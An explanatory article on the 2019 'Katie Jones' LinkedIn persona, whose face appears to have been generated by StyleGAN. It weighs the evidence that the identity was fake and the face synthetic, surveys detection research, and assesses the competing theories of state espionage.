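# "Katie Jones," the 2019 LinkedIn profile with an AI-generated face

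## How the profile appeared, was exposed and vanished

"Katie Jones" was a profile on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, that described a researcher on Russia at a Washington think tank. Someone created it in early 2019, and 52 people accepted its invitations that spring, including US officials and foreign-policy specialists. No such researcher existed, and specialists who examined the photograph concluded that a computer program had generated the face. Raphael Satter exposed the profile on 13 June 2019 in *Experts*, an article for the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. Nobody has publicly established who ran the profile or why.

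Invented identities, or personas, were common on LinkedIn long before Jones. Their makers usually steal a picture from another profile or use a stock photograph, according to *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns* (Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa, 2019), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The Jones picture looked as if it came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. Giles and colleagues think the profile may be the first publicly recorded case of a "malign influence campaign" using such an image. The evidence does not establish that the profile was part of such a campaign, since the same study lists a practical joke among its possible purposes.

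### How strangers connect on LinkedIn

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had about 645 million members in 2019, according to Social Media Today. Members post a public profile much like a CV, with a photograph, employer, job title and degrees. Any member can invite another to connect. If the other accepts, the two become "connections", and other members can often see the link.

People on Facebook mostly deal with family and friends, while LinkedIn's users are looking for jobs, staff or business. They send CVs and pitches to strangers all the time, so an invitation from an unknown name is unremarkable. Satter interviewed roughly 40 of Jones's connections, and many told him they routinely accept such invitations. LinkedIn also allows members to have many more connections, up to 30,000 compared with Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends.

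In 2019, LinkedIn members could list any employer without verification. LinkedIn did not notify the employer, which had no way to remove the claim. Social Media Today found 217 people on LinkedIn who listed it as their workplace. Some were genuine contributors, but many were strangers to the Social Media Today writer who reported the figure, and several claimed to hold that writer's job.

Jonas Parello-Plesner, a think-tank programme director whom spies had once approached through LinkedIn, told Satter that accepting an invitation there can look to other users like vouching for the sender. People who accept drop their own guard, he said, and "get others to lower their guard" as well. On this account, the first few acceptances are the hardest to get, and each makes the next a little easier. Giles and colleagues argue instead that the people who accepted Jones had never had their guard up on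 LinkedIn.

### March to June 2019

The profile showed a red-haired woman in her thirties. According to her CV, she held degrees in Russian studies from the University of Michigan and had spent several years at a prominent Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), as a fellow working on Russia and Eurasia. The account became active in March 2019. The people Satter spoke to had connected with it between early March and early April.

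One invitation went to Keir Giles, a Russia specialist with links to the London think tank Chatham House. He had reason to be careful because he had recently been a target of a separate espionage operation against critics of Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company. He told Satter that he "ought to have heard of her" if she had spent years working on Russia at CSIS.

The account of what happened next comes mainly from Munira Mustaffa, a former analyst at a counter-terrorism centre in Kuala Lumpur, whose recollections appear in Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes and LinkedIn* (2019). She does not name the contact who brought her the case, but she describes him as a well-known British expert on Russian defence. That fits Giles, who later wrote the NATO centre's study with her and Kim Hartmann. The contact had read through the profile and run a reverse image search, which found no copies of the picture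 elsewhere on the web. He asked Mustaffa to look, and she found nothing either. She could not find any publications, which was odd for a research fellow in a field where most people know one another. He then checked with CSIS.

Mustaffa kept returning to the photograph. She is a hobby photographer who often uses Photoshop, and she first took a blurred earlobe for clumsy retouching. Then she could not think why anyone would retouch an earlobe. After noticing other oddities, she went to a website that generates faces of people who don't exist, produced about half a dozen, and found the same flaws in them.

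CSIS knew about the profile by 2 April. Giles and colleagues cite an e-mail of that date in which the think tank replied that its "first guess is a Russian troll", and they add, with some irritation, that it took no further action. They also observe that the account seemed to stop sending invitations before anyone suspected it. Connections dating from early April are consistent with this, because people can leave an invitation unanswered for weeks. Paul Winfree, a former White House official who connected with Jones on 28 March, told Satter that he rarely logs on and approves whatever has piled up when he does. LinkedIn's logs would show when the last invitation went out.

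Giles took the story to the AP, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with US security clearances. Accounts differ on how long Satter then worked on it. Giles and colleagues call his investigation "months-long", but Satter wrote on Twitter on 13 June that the profile had come to his attention "last month", in a message reproduced in PCMag's *LinkedIn Profile With AI-Generated Pic Tried to Schmooze With DC Insiders*. That would mean May, and an investigation of between two and six weeks. Satter is the better source on his own work, though his tweet may be imprecise. He investigated thoroughly, tracking down most of the 52 connections and putting questions to CSIS, the university, several specialists in generated images, LinkedIn, and the persona itself.

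On 12 June, the day before the AP story came out, Mustaffa posted on Twitter that Katie Jones did not exist, in messages that Sophos, a security company, later collected. The same day, a presentation on future threats at a conference in Riga included the rhetorical question of whether someone could use fake faces for nefarious purposes. The AP published its story on the morning of Thursday, 13 June. Members of the US Congress held their first hearing devoted mainly to artificially generated imagery that day.

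Accounts differ on who "discovered" Jones. Satter credits Giles with flagging the profile first, and Silicon Republic follows him, while Malwarebytes credits Mustaffa. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as discovery, since Giles flagged the profile and Mustaffa, by her own account, worked out what was wrong with the face. She also says her contact grew suspicious before she had seen the profile.

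### The identity checks

The AP asked the two institutions on the CV about Jones. Andrew Schwartz, a spokesman for CSIS, replied that "no one named Katie Jones works for us." The University of Michigan could not find anyone by that name who had earned the degrees she claimed. According to PCMag, these false credentials, rather than the odd-looking photograph, confirmed that the profile was a sham. They remain the strongest evidence in the case because they rest on staff and student records and can be assessed without skill in judging digital images.

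The pieces of evidence are not equally strong. The CSIS reply is close to conclusive about the job, because an employer knows whom it employs. But on its own, it doesn't rule out a real Katie Jones who had padded her CV. Plenty of people do that, and Social Media Today suspected it of some of the strangers on its own list. Searching for the name alone could not have helped, since ClearanceJobs counted hundreds of Katie Joneses on LinkedIn. Michigan's answer narrows the possibilities considerably. A search like the university's might miss a graduate who had since changed her name, but she would also have to be a real Russia specialist who listed a false employer, had no publications and was unknown to the people who work on Russia for a living.

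Satter also wrote to the persona through LinkedIn and at an AOL e-mail address that went with the profile, but got no reply to either message. He told Giles that the second was "asking her to comment on the fact that she did not exist". A real person would have had good reason to answer that, though someone caught inflating a CV might also have kept quiet. The AOL address proves little. Christopher Burgess, the former CIA officer who wrote the ClearanceJobs article, thought it might make the persona look long established but was an unlikely choice for a professional in her thirties.

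The empty reverse image search is the weakest evidence, because the search engine may only have missed the original. In a case from September 2019, Robert Knake's *Hey LinkedIn, Sean Brown Does Not Work at CFR* described a profile whose owner claimed to work at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the think tank where Knake was a fellow. Google's image search found no match for the photograph, and Knake concluded from a forensic tool that someone had edited it heavily. He later corrected himself, because it was an ordinary picture of a real journalist, Sean Silcoff, from his page at the Canadian newspaper the *Globe and Mail*.

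Together, the checks justify the AP's flat statement that Katie Jones does not exist, in the sense that no person had the career on that profile. They do not indicate who wrote the profile.

### The disappearance

Satter reported that the account vanished from LinkedIn shortly after the AP asked the company for comment. According to Sophos, he elsewhere put the interval at about 36 hours. The AP's picture of the profile is dated 11 June. If the agency took it from the live page, the account was still up ten weeks after CSIS learned of it. Neither Satter nor Giles and his co-authors mention anyone reporting the account to LinkedIn in the meantime.

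LinkedIn appears never to have said publicly that it removed the profile, or why. Most coverage assumed that it had, and ClearanceJobs stated this as fact without citing any confirmation from the company. LinkedIn gave the AP a general statement that it routinely acted against fake accounts, adding, "we recommend you connect with people you know and trust, not just anyone." Silicon Republic had only a similar line about closing fake accounts on discovery.

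LinkedIn most likely removed the profile. Fake accounts break its terms of service, and Paul Rockwell, its head of trust and safety, told Digiday that the company's response often includes a permanent restriction. But whoever ran the profile may also have had warning, because the AP had written to the persona directly and Mustaffa was discussing it on Twitter the day before publication. An operator who read any of this could have closed the account. Who closed it matters because platforms hold login records and network addresses that outside investigators lack. If LinkedIn examined the account before removing it, the company might know much more about its origin than anyone has published.

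Outsiders who reported a fake profile could wait a while for LinkedIn to act. Knake and CFR's chief information officer both reported the "Sean Brown" profile, but about a week later it was still up and gaining connections. Knake complained that the reporting form had no space to explain that the man did not work at CFR. LinkedIn also had no way of knowing that Knake himself worked there. The profile was gone by 11 September, after Knake had written about it.

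One figure in the AP story needs correcting, or at least explaining. Satter paraphrased LinkedIn as saying it had removed "thousands" of fake accounts in the first three months of 2019. Two months after the story, Rockwell published figures, reported by GeekWire, showing that LinkedIn had acted against 21.6 million fake accounts from January to June. The company repeated the total in November in its first transparency report on content removal, which the Daily Herald covered in *LinkedIn reports takedowns of fake profiles, violence and even child exploitation*. Abril (2019), in *LinkedIn Removed 60 Million Spam Posts in the First Half of 2019*, noted that LinkedIn considered fake accounts and spam the site's biggest problems.

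Most of the 21.6 million never became visible profiles. According to the breakdown that Social Media Today quotes, LinkedIn blocked 19.5 million at registration, restricted 2 million more before any member had complained, and restricted 67,400 after members reported them. (LinkedIn gives the share blocked at registration as 95 per cent, but by its own numbers the share is about 90.) A fair comparison with the AP's figure excludes the blocked registrations, which leaves just over 2 million accounts in six months, or about a million a quarter if the pace was steady. Even the accounts that members reported would average about 34,000 a quarter. The AP's "thousands" is therefore either a very loose paraphrase or a count of some narrower class of account that the story does not specify.

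Jones's account was among the small share of fakes that got through registration and stayed up for about three months. The totals count only the fakes that LinkedIn caught, so they don't show how many others did the same. Digiday reported that the number of fake profiles on the site was unclear.

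## The evidence that the face was computer-generated

The evidence that the face was computer-generated comes from people who looked at the photograph and recognised flaws typical of one kind of image generator. The records at CSIS and Michigan established that nobody had Jones's career, but the photograph could still have shown a real woman whose picture the search engines had missed.

### How a GAN makes a face

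A GAN has two networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. During training, the discriminator receives both photographs and generated images. The training program repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to improve its estimates, and the generator so that the discriminator gives its images higher probabilities. At first the generator's output is noise, but over many rounds it comes to look like a face.

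*Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) writes out the objective on which both networks train:

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real photograph drawn at random from the training collection, and E means the average over many draws. The first term is close to zero when the discriminator gives real photographs scores near 1, and the second term is close to zero when it gives generated images scores near 0. Each term becomes more negative as the scores move away from those values. Training the discriminator pushes V up, while training the generator, which affects only the second term, pushes it down.

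Suppose the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every generated image 0.1. Then V is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1), or about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than give every image 0.5, V falls to about −1.39. At this theoretical end point, generated images as a group have the same statistics as the photographs. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this version as a zero-sum game, since one network's loss is exactly the other's gain. In practice, the discriminator rejects the generator's poor early images with near certainty, and the second term then hardly changes when the images improve slightly. Programmers therefore usually train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

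A trained generator computes the whole image from random numbers, using patterns it has learned from the training photographs, so there are no source pictures of the eyes or the hair for an investigator to find. Some accounts of the Jones case wrongly describe the process as a kind of collage. PCMag wrote that the algorithms pluck hair, eyes and mouths from various photographs and merge them, and Mustaffa also thought she was looking at a composite of different elements.

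### StyleGAN and thispersondoesnotexist.com

The relevant GAN is StyleGAN, which Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila developed at the graphics-chip maker Nvidia and described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). For training, they collected 70,000 high-quality pictures of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr and used software to align and crop them. Turning down one of the model's settings pulls every face towards a single average face, with fewer flaws but less individuality.

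Nvidia released the code in February 2019, according to the Which Face Is Real? website's *Methodology* page. On 11 February Phillip Wang, a 33-year-old software engineer, put a trained copy online at thispersondoesnotexist.com. The site showed only one face, and each refresh generated a new one from 512 numbers. In a message quoted in PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don't Exist* (2019), Wang wrote that he wanted to "raise some public awareness for this technology". The site soon had more than 4 million visits, he told Inverse for *'This Person Does Not Exist' Has Spawned a Host of A.I.-Powered Copycats*.

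The Jones account became active in March, when anyone with a web browser could already get such a face in seconds for free. The timing suggests that the picture came from Wang's site but doesn't prove it, because anyone with some technical skill could also have run Nvidia's code. Either way, the face is weak evidence that the operator was well equipped.

### Where the flaws come from

A generator learns that earrings come in pairs, or that a wall continues behind someone's head, only as far as these regularities recur in the training pictures and affect the discriminator's score. Every training picture has eyes, a nose and a mouth in much the same arrangement, so the model has many consistent examples to learn from. Earrings vary widely in shape, many people wear none, and the two sit on opposite sides of the picture, so the model has to match distant details from relatively few examples.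 Loose hair is a mass of fine strands, each crossing a different background, and the background can be almost anything.

*BLADERUNNER* (Wong, 2022), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, illustrates the results, which include mismatched earrings and glasses, hats that turn into hair, and "monstrosities" where a second person should be. *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, a guide from Which Face Is Real?, describes another common fault of the first StyleGAN, shiny blobs that look like water splotches on an old print. The blobs often appeared at the edge of the hair. According to the guide, the flaws vary, and many images have only a few.

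The position of the eyes is also too regular. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces* that the generated faces are all aligned the same way because the training photographs were. Farid averaged 400 faces from StyleGAN2, the next version of StyleGAN, and the eyes came out almost perfectly sharp. When he averaged 400 profile photographs of his own LinkedIn connections, he got a nondescript blur. The generated pictures also tend to show a person only from the neck up, while real profile photographs include more of the shoulders. By 2022 checking the position of the eyes was a familiar test. NPR's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake* (2022), about profiles that Stanford researchers had found, called the central position of the eyes "a telltale sign".

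### What the examiners saw

Three people gave detailed accounts of the Jones photograph. Mustaffa described her findings to Malwarebytes, and Hao Li, who directed a computer graphics laboratory at the University of Southern California, described his to Satter. Silicon Republic reported the findings of Mario Klingemann, a German artist who had worked with generated portraits for years. A dash in the table means that the person didn't mention that part of the picture in their published remarks.

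| Part of the picture | Mustaffa | Li | Klingemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | Blurred earlobe | – | Scale-like effect on the upper earlobe |
| Hair | Halo around the strands | Glow around the hair | – |
| Eyes | Not aligned | Inconsistencies around the eyes | – |
| Cheeks | – | Smudges on the left cheek | Striations and smudges |
| Background | Distortions that looked "pulled" | – | – |

At least two of the three remarked on each area except the background, where Mustaffa's experience as a photographer helped. To Mustaffa, the shapes behind Jones looked as though someone had dragged the picture about with Photoshop's Liquify tool, though a casual viewer might have taken them for bokeh, the soft blur of an out-of-focus background. The AP also pointed to the left earring, which appeared "blurry" or "melted", according to PCMag.

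Mustaffa's remark about the eyes meant that they did not line up with each other, while Farid's test concerns their position in the frame. None of the three is on record as having measured that position.

They were all very sure. Klingemann, who said he had reviewed tens of thousands of generated images, told Satter, "I'm convinced that it's a fake face." Li called the picture "a typical GAN" and added, "I'll bet money on it." Mustaffa wrote on Twitter that she had counted more than 15 markers. In a tweet that Sophos reproduced, Chris Schmidt, who said he had looked at thousands of such pictures, declared the photograph "100%" the work of StyleGAN or a closely related model. Satter himself was more careful and wrote that the face "appeared" to be artificial.

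### How far inspection by eye can go

The agreement is some evidence that the face was computer-generated. Li and Klingemann knew these images well, and they pointed to specific faults of the kind that early GANs produced. But they were answering a reporter who suspected the profile was fake, and Schmidt was responding to the published story, so none of them examined the picture blind. Mustaffa already believed that Jones did not exist when she began to study the photograph. Comparing it with faces from Wang's site was sensible, but a complete check would also have looked for the same flaws in ordinary LinkedIn portraits, which people retouch and websites compress. Giles and colleagues state as fact that the face was computer-generated, but two of them had examined the profile at the start, so their study is not a separate confirmation.

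They also call the empty reverse image search "a key indicator" that something was unusual about the picture. It is some evidence that the face was generated, because a stolen photograph usually comes from the web, where a search may find it, whereas a newly generated face has no earlier copy. Mustaffa was too confident in thinking it almost impossible for a stolen picture of that kind to leave no trace, since Google's search failed to match the stolen photograph on the "Sean Brown" profile. A picture that had never been online would also have produced an empty result.

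The AP's publication of the photograph was arguably a better way to find out whether the woman was real. The picture circulated worldwide in June 2019, and the accounts of the case mention nobody who recognised her. That makes it less likely that the photograph showed a real person, although plenty of people never read stories about fake LinkedIn profiles.

No one appears to have published a computational test of the photograph or traced the image file to a particular website or model. Giles and colleagues discuss neural networks that could already detect pixel-level manipulation, but they report no result for Jones. The most decisive test would be to search for input numbers that make StyleGAN reproduce the picture. A near-perfect match would be very hard to explain unless StyleGAN had generated it.

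### How well people spot synthetic faces

Experiments give some reason to distrust confident judgements made by eye. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to sort real faces from StyleGAN2 faces. The participants were right 48.2 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. A second group, given some training and feedback on each answer, reached 59 per cent.

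This result does not apply directly to the people who examined the Jones picture. Nightingale and Farid had removed pictures with obvious flaws, on the reasonable assumption that a deceiver would do the same. Whoever made the Jones profile either did not check for flaws or did not notice them. The picture also appears to predate StyleGAN2, and its examiners had far more practice than ordinary volunteers. The Malwarebytes writer who interviewed Mustaffa tried the Which Face Is Real? game, which shows a real and a generated face side by side, and picked correctly 50 times in a row. He concluded that it "really is quite easy" with a bit of practice, which may have been true of the faces on that site in 2019.

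*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Katie Gray, Josh Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 664 people could detect faces generated by StyleGAN3. Some were super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to remember and match faces. Without training, people of ordinary ability identified only 31 per cent of the fakes, and super-recognisers 41 per cent. After about five minutes of instruction in flaws such as odd hair and teeth, the figures were 51 and 64 per cent. Because training helped both groups by a similar amount, the researchers thought super-recognisers were also using other cues.

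The habit of looking for flaws is worth teaching, and Mustaffa's method was sound, but even the trained super-recognisers missed about a third of the fakes. None of the Jones examiners published a measured error rate, so nobody can convert "I'll bet money on it" into a probability.

### Detectors with known error rates

In 2023, LinkedIn staff working with Farid published methods that do have measured error rates. *Exposing GAN-Generated Profile Photos From Compact Embeddings*, by Mundra, Aniano Porcile and colleagues, describes the first, which relies on the regular alignment of StyleGAN faces. The method shrinks each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and converts it to greyscale. It then uses principal components analysis to find the 128 basic patterns that, added together in different amounts, best rebuild a set of StyleGAN faces. Those patterns rebuild other StyleGAN faces well but real profile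 photographs badly, especially around the eyes.

Using the rebuilding error alone, the method caught 71.7 per cent of faces from the first StyleGAN while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of real photographs. A classifier that used the amounts of the 128 patterns caught 99.6 per cent of faces from the three StyleGAN versions, with the same false-alarm rate. When Mundra and colleagues cropped up to 12 pixels from each edge and retrained the classifier, the share it caught fell to 77.9 per cent.

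A test like this could have added a lot to the evidence in the Jones case. Suppose someone who knew about the false CV thought the face was equally likely to be synthetic or real. At those error rates, a positive result is about a hundred times as likely for a StyleGAN face as for a real one, so it would raise the probability that the face was synthetic from 50 to about 99 per cent. The method works on tiny images, so the small size of the published screenshot would not necessarily prevent the test, though an unknown crop would weaken it.

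The same detector's results would be much less convincing if LinkedIn ran it on every member, because synthetic faces are rare. If one picture in 2,000 is synthetic, a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate will flag about 20 real people for every fake. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) describes a search of about 15 million Twitter profile pictures with a different detector, which missed about 3 per cent of known fakes. It flagged 7,723 pictures, or 0.052 per cent. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024) gives a lower bound of between 0.021 and 0.044 per cent of active Twitter users. For that estimate, two of the researchers checked the flagged pictures by eye to remove false alarms, looking for much the same defects as Mustaffa had.

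The second LinkedIn detector covers more kinds of generator. In *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild*, Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 30,000 real profile photographs and 30,000 generated faces. Some of the generated faces came from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a written description. When set to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of real photographs, the network caught 98 per cent of new faces from the generators it had trained on, including 98.9 per cent of those from the first StyleGAN. It caught an average of 84.5 per cent of faces from generators it had not trained on.

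The network seems to respond to the structure of a face and not just to digital artefacts. Turning the pictures upside down cut its success rate from 98 to 77.7 per cent, while mirroring them made no difference. It also failed to detect any generated image without a face, although the researchers note that some of their real pictures had no faces either, which may have trained the network to classify such images as real. Both papers state that LinkedIn does not use the method described to take action against members.

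### Whether the 2019 signs still help

The signs in the Jones photograph are of little use against current generators. Farid points out that diffusion models do not share StyleGAN's fixed alignment, so the position of the eyes no longer identifies a generated face. Mundra and colleagues tried one of their StyleGAN detectors on faces from Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. It flagged 0.9 per cent of them and 1 per cent of real photographs, so it could not tell the two apart. The broader detector caught only 19.4 per cent of faces from Midjourney, an image generator that was not in its training set. Aniano Porcile and colleagues expected that adding such images to the training set would largely fix this, but a detector would then need retraining whenever a new generator appeared.

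The visible flaws have also become less common. Aniano Porcile and colleagues observe that generators seem to correct such faults over time, and Which Face Is Real? predicted that the water splotches would disappear in later models. A smeared earlobe or melted earring is still a reason to suspect that a picture came from an older GAN, since people can still make or reuse such pictures. But a clean portrait with matching earrings is not evidence that its subject exists.

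## The evidence that a state was behind it

Those who suspect that an intelligence service ran Katie Jones point mainly to the people the profile reached. Among its 52 connections, Satter found a deputy assistant secretary of state, a senior aide to a senator, and experts from the centrist Brookings Institution and the right-wing Heritage Foundation. Paul Winfree, the former White House official, was being considered for a seat on the Federal Reserve's board. Giles and colleagues add a former one-star general who had served as US defence attaché in Moscow. Most of the 52 were in the United States and worked on Russia.

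### The connections and the missing messages

Some of Jones's other connections would be odd choices for a spy interested in Russia. They included specialists on China, energy and cyber security, a public relations specialist in Las Vegas, and the Moscow-based director of an American refrigeration company. The executive worked in Russia, but it is hard to see what an intelligence service would want from the publicist.

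These outliers matter less than they might seem to, because the 52 are only the people who accepted Jones's invitations. Nobody outside LinkedIn knows how many the operator sent. The list will overrepresent people who accept every invitation and leave out wary ones. Giles, for example, is missing because he had doubts before clicking "accept", according to ClearanceJobs (2019).

None of the 40 or so connections Satter interviewed admitted receiving a message from Jones. Malwarebytes wondered whether anyone who fell for the ruse would own up to it, and officials with security clearances would have particular reason to keep quiet. About a dozen other connections gave no interview. If Jones had written to three of the 52, picked at random, the chance that Satter interviewed none of the three would be about 1 per cent. For a single recipient it would be 23 per cent. These figures assume that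 everyone answered honestly and that recipients were no more likely than others to avoid a reporter, and neither assumption is safe. If Jones had written to many of her connections, somebody would probably have told Satter, but one or two private conversations could have stayed secret.

Giles and colleagues report that the persona also did not respond to messages and invitations from other people on LinkedIn, which is strange for an account meant to build relationships. But they do not date these attempts, so the operator may already have stopped logging in.

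### The case for espionage

Satter reported that experts who reviewed the profile's activity found it typical of espionage on LinkedIn. He named only one of them, Jonas Parello-Plesner, who told him, "It smells a lot like some sort of state-run operation."

Parello-Plesner was drawing on his own experience, which he described to the New York Times in *How China uses LinkedIn to recruit spies abroad*, an article republished by the Australian broadcaster SBS. In 2011 a user called Grace Woo, who claimed to work for a headhunting company in Hangzhou named DRHR, contacted him on the site. Before he visited Beijing the following year, she invited him to meet the company and asked for an image of his passport, which he refused to send. He agreed to a meeting at a Beijing hotel, where three middle-aged men without business cards met him instead of Woo and offered to fund his research. He told the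 New Orleans radio station WWNO (2019) that when he asked whether they would support his think tank, they replied that they wanted to support him individually. He reported the meeting to British officials. In December 2017 German domestic intelligence named DRHR as a front for Chinese agents, and LinkedIn closed its account and Woo's.

Parello-Plesner had good reason to trust his instincts about his own case. Woo had written to him, asked for his passport and arranged a meeting, and an intelligence agency later identified her supposed employer. With Jones, though, he had only a false profile and its connections to go on, so "smells a lot like" fairly describes the strength of that evidence.

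The AP story also cited the case of Kevin Mallory, a retired CIA officer whom a US court had sentenced to 20 years in prison the month before. According to ClearanceJobs (2018), Mallory said a man calling himself Richard Yang had approached him on LinkedIn as a recruiter for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Mallory replied in February 2017 and travelled to Shanghai in March and April to meet a Michael Yang, who claimed to work for a Chinese think tank.

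The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage* describes the evidence against Mallory. Michael Yang gave him a Samsung phone for covert communication, and the FBI found exchanges on it about selling classified information. A camera in a FedEx shop filmed Mallory scanning secret documents onto a memory card, which agents later found hidden in his home. The prosecutors' list of trial evidence included no LinkedIn logs. Mallory's conviction establishes that Chinese intelligence has recruited an American through LinkedIn, but it has no direct link to Jones. The method also differs, since Mallory's recruiters began by messaging him and met him within weeks.

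Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean whom Chinese intelligence recruited in 2015, is a closer match. His LinkedIn connections included think-tank experts, State Department staff, retired commanders and Pentagon officials who specialised in China. Several remembered accepting him without much thought, according to a Financial Times report that BusinessDay cites. Apart from the China specialists, Jones had much the same kinds of connections. But Yeo used his own name and went on to offer people work. He pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power, and a federal court sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

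The New York Times article describes another similar case. Someone claiming to be a research fellow at the California Institute of Technology befriended a former Obama White House official on LinkedIn, using a profile that showed connections to White House aides and ambassadors. No such fellow existed. The article does not establish who ran that profile either, so it does not add to the evidence that a state was behind Katie Jones.

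William Evanina, director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, was talking about Chinese spying on LinkedIn in general, rather than Jones in particular, when he spoke to Satter for the AP story. He said it was more efficient to "sit behind a computer in Shanghai" and send requests to 30,000 targets than to dispatch spies to the United States. Readers could easily have concluded from this that US counterintelligence blamed China for Jones. Evanina told the New York Times almost the same thing two months later.

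CSIS first guessed that a Russian troll was behind the profile, but nobody has published any evidence for this. Jones's supposed speciality makes Russia an obvious suspect, and Giles and colleagues note that Russia's most evident hostile activity on LinkedIn has been the aggressive targeting of people it sees as critics. But other governments, and some private clients, would also like to know what Washington's Russia specialists are thinking.

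That leaves the choice of targets as the main evidence that a state was behind the profile. Spies do use fake profiles, but this adds little, because LinkedIn deals with millions of fakes and intelligence services can be responsible for only a small share of them. A fake profile of a Russia fellow that connects with a former defence attaché to Moscow is much more suspicious than a typical fake, but people other than spies might want those connections too.

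### Rival explanations

Giles and colleagues list five possible purposes for the profile and say there may be others. One is spearphishing, in which an attacker uses a trusted identity to send malware to a chosen person. The operator might also have wanted to get invited to events, map who knows whom in a policy field, test the persona before a later operation, or simply play a joke. Giles and colleagues think they can probably rule out a sixth purpose, lending credibility to another fake profile in Jones's network, because the AP tried so thoroughly to track down her contacts.

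Another possible purpose is commercial. Wong reported in 2022 that recruiters had begun using synthetic faces on fake accounts to find clients. The table compares what is known about Jones with what we would expect for each purpose.

| Purpose | Likely targets | Likely messages | Likely timing | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting sources | People with secrets or inside knowledge | Conversation, then an offer | Approach at once, or after a patient wait | Good on targets, poor on messages |
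| Targeted malware | A few valuable people | A link or attachment | After gaining some trust | Good on targets; no known message or infection |
| Access to events | Organisers and regular guests | Registrations, perhaps none to connections | Close to event dates | Unclear; no organiser has reported one |
| Mapping networks | Well-connected people in one field | None needed | Invitations stop when enough people accept | Good, apart from a few outliers |
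| Test run | People who resemble later targets | None needed | Short, then abandoned | Good, but almost any record would fit |
| Joke | Anyone amusing to fool | Optional | Whenever the joker loses interest | Possible; nobody has claimed it |
| Commercial use | Possible clients or recruits | A sales pitch or job offer | Soon after connecting | Poor; nobody reported a pitch |

Mapping networks and a test run are the explanations that fit best, because neither requires sending a message. Once someone has accepted an invitation, an operator can often see that person's connections, so 52 acceptances could reveal a much larger part of the field. The invitations apparently stopped before anyone grew suspicious, which would also make sense if the operator already had what he or she wanted. A test run fits the same facts, but it would fit nearly any short-lived fake account, so the fit is weaker evidence.

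If the profile was meant for recruitment or malware, someone may have interrupted the operator before the messages began. Giles and colleagues consider this possible. But the account apparently stayed open for about two months after CSIS learned of it, which was plenty of time to write to the defence attaché. LinkedIn can show members who has looked at their profiles, so an alert operator might have noticed people checking the account and given up. The plan may also have involved a longer wait.

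Sophos describes one such malware operation, in which a suspected Iranian hacking group it calls TG-2889 built a network of false LinkedIn profiles. Five of the main personas posed as recruitment consultants, which gave them a pretext for contacting people, and real members endorsed some of the personas. Sophos judged that the group probably used the trust it had gained for spearphishing. Jones had no such pretext, and no other false profiles are known to have supported hers.

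Knowing the profile's purpose would not identify its operator. A state might map a policy network, but so might a private intelligence firm. Security researchers could have been testing the platform, as they did in 2010 with "Robin Sage", an invented woman whom event organisers invited to conferences without checking who she was. However, researchers usually publish such experiments, and nobody has come forward about Jones. Malwarebytes suggested that someone might have picked a face at random from a website without foreseeing the fuss. This might explain the picture, but the detailed CV and the many Russia specialists suggest more planning.

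### Comparison with the 2026 Five Eyes warning

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, published *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a joint bulletin on recruitment by Chinese military intelligence. It describes intelligence officers, or people working with them, who pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms outside China. They advertise jobs for foreign-policy and defence analysts and rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. They may interview candidates by video, then ask for a trial report on a subject such as the Indo-Pacific. They later ask for more privileged material, and the conversation usually moves to an encrypted messaging service. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report.

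*Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes a similar approach to ICIJ reporters. Someone calling himself "William Harrison", supposedly from a firm in Singapore, offered them $300 per article plus bonuses. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name.

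Jones has little in common with this pattern except her audience, since the bulletin lists think-tank employees among the people at risk. She had no cover company and advertised no job, and nobody Satter interviewed described being asked for a report or offered money. She posed as a colleague in the same field, not as a client or employer. John Demers, a senior Justice Department official, said in WABE's *People Are Looking At Your LinkedIn Profile. They Might Be Chinese Spies* that the number of Americans a service must approach to turn one is "significantly high". Jones's 52 connections are few for that purpose, unless her profile was one of many.

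The mismatch is only weak evidence against a state, because methods change. According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, recruiters are moving from contacting targets directly on LinkedIn to posting advertisements that bring the targets to them. Yeo's handlers had already told him in 2018 to set up a fake consultancy and post fake jobs, according to ClearanceJobs (2020). The Five Eyes bulletin is about Chinese military intelligence, so it has no bearing on how a Russian service would have behaved in 2019.

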